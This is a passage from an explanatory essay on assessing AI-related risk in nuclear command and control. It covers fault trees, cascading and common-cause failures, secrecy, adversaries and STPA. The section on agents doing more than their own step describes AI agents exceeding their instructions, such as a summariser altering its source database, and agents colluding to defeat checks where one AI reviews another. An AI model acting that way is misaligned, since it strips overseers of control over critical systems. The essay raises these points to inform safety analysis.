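All of these safeguards depend on the analyst having listed the right steps and failures. Step-by-step analysis is weakest when every step seems to work. For example, warning software might give a signal a 60 per cent chance of being a missile. An AI-written summary might then call an attack "likely", and planning software that can't represent uncertainty might treat the attack as a fact and rank responses to it. Each program would have done roughly what its designers wanted, but the leader would not be told that the attack was uncertain.

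Shanahan calls such effects cascading and warns that small errors could have disproportionate consequences once several AI models are connected. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies that map the ways AI in neighbouring systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous. He says no current model or simulation can capture the whole American command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but insufficient.

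Errors can also reinforce themselves. If one side's software misclassifies an opponent's launcher movements as attack preparations, leaders may raise their own alert level. The opponent then moves more launchers, and the software rates an attack as more likely. An ordinary fault tree runs only from causes to a final event, so it cannot easily represent a result that becomes a cause.

A common-cause failure is easier to add to a tree, but only if the analyst knows about it. CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, treats AI becoming a single point of failure as one of the main factors in nuclear risk. Two contractors might sell separate warning and intelligence tools built on the same model, and a government that didn't ask about this would count them as independent.

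Safeguards can produce errors. The false alarm of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD sent constantly to check that its lines were working. An analyst who adds a new check therefore has to treat it as another step that can fail.

### Secrecy, people and opponents

Outside analysts lack current data, and officials who have the data can't publish their calculations for others to criticise. Secrecy also limits what people inside a government know. A warning officer may not know that an intelligence report came partly from a model, and an AI company may not know what its model is used for. The analyst needs both facts to fill in one row of the list.

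For several countries, the list is mostly guesswork. This matters because the world's total risk depends largely on the most dangerous state. If eight of the nine nuclear-armed states met Saltini and Pan's ceiling and the ninth had a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. Saltini and Pan expect that states that feel outmatched may accept more risk from AI to make decisions faster.

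People don't always follow the procedure that analysts write down. In 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile launch officers in Montana were involved in cheating on proficiency tests. An analyst who relied on those test scores would have overestimated how well crews knew their procedures. But people can also be safer than a simple diagram suggests, as when Petrov rejected his computer's warning.

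Opponents can deliberately cause failures at the worst moment, a problem that reactor engineers mostly don't face. An attacker could send false data while a backup radar was under repair and the staff were busy with another alarm. Two failures that would rarely coincide by chance could then happen together. Opponents also adapt, so a test that a model passed last year may be a poor guide to how it would handle an attack designed after the model's release. Shanahan expects adversaries to use faked statements by leaders and tailored disinformation, which could corrupt the political knowledge that people have used to recognise false alarms.

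### When an AI system does more than its own step

Analysts who list steps assume that each part does only its own work, but AI agents may do more. Williams writes for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that agents able to plan and act with little human control are already entering core government functions. The Straits Times reports that Sisson proposes her rule on cyberattacks partly because an autonomous system could exceed its instructions.

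If an agent that should only summarise reports can also change the database they come from, the analyst has put it in one row when it belongs in several, which is a serious problem for the method. Agents that communicate with each other can also defeat a check in which one AI system reviews another. Bianco and Paul suggest that several AI systems may be needed to check each other's sources and reasoning. This would add protection only if the systems were separate, so a reviewer should test their separation as well as the accuracy of each system.

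An analyst can partly repair the list by recording everything an agent can reach, as well as its assigned task. A classifier that only takes in an image and returns a label can reach little beyond its task, but an agent that can write code and use other programs could reach much more.

### Methods built around interactions

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the idea that many accidents in complex systems result from poor control, even when no part has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a well-known example. Its legs and software both worked as designed, but the software most likely registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

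An analyst using STPA begins with the losses to prevent, such as a nuclear launch based on a false warning. The next task is to draw who or what controls what, including the information that comes back to each controller. The analyst then takes each order or decision and looks for four ways in which it could be dangerous. Applied to an order that sends bomber crews to their aircraft, they would look like this:

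| Type of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order when it is needed | Bombers stay on the ground during a real attack |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | Crews start their engines after a false alarm, and an opponent sees it |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Crews receive it before anyone has checked the sensors |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Crews stay on alert after officers have dismissed the alarm |

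For each case, the analyst works out what could lead the controller to do this, such as late information or a false belief about the situation. This would find problems that a search for broken parts could miss. In June 1980, for example, the airborne command post took off after the alarm was known to be false. Its crew were correctly following their routine, but the routine was poorly coordinated with the news that the alarm was false.

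Leveson says analysts used the method to look for ways the American missile defence system could launch an interceptor by mistake, and found so many that officials delayed deployment by about six months. That task was close to the one here, although interceptors aren't nuclear weapons.

STPA also suits AI agents better than a list of separate steps does. The analyst can write a rule such as "the planning agent must never change sensor data", then ask what enforces it and how anyone would know if the agent broke it. STPA can also represent feedback between two countries, because the diagram can include the opponent as another controller that acts on what it sees.

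STPA produces a long list of dangerous situations without estimating how likely each one is, so it can't show whether a system meets a numerical limit on risk or which repair should come first. Secrecy limits it as much as any other method, because analysts can't map the controls of a system they aren't allowed to see. STPA and event trees work better together. Analysts could use STPA to find the interactions, then use event trees and drills to compare the ones they can measure.
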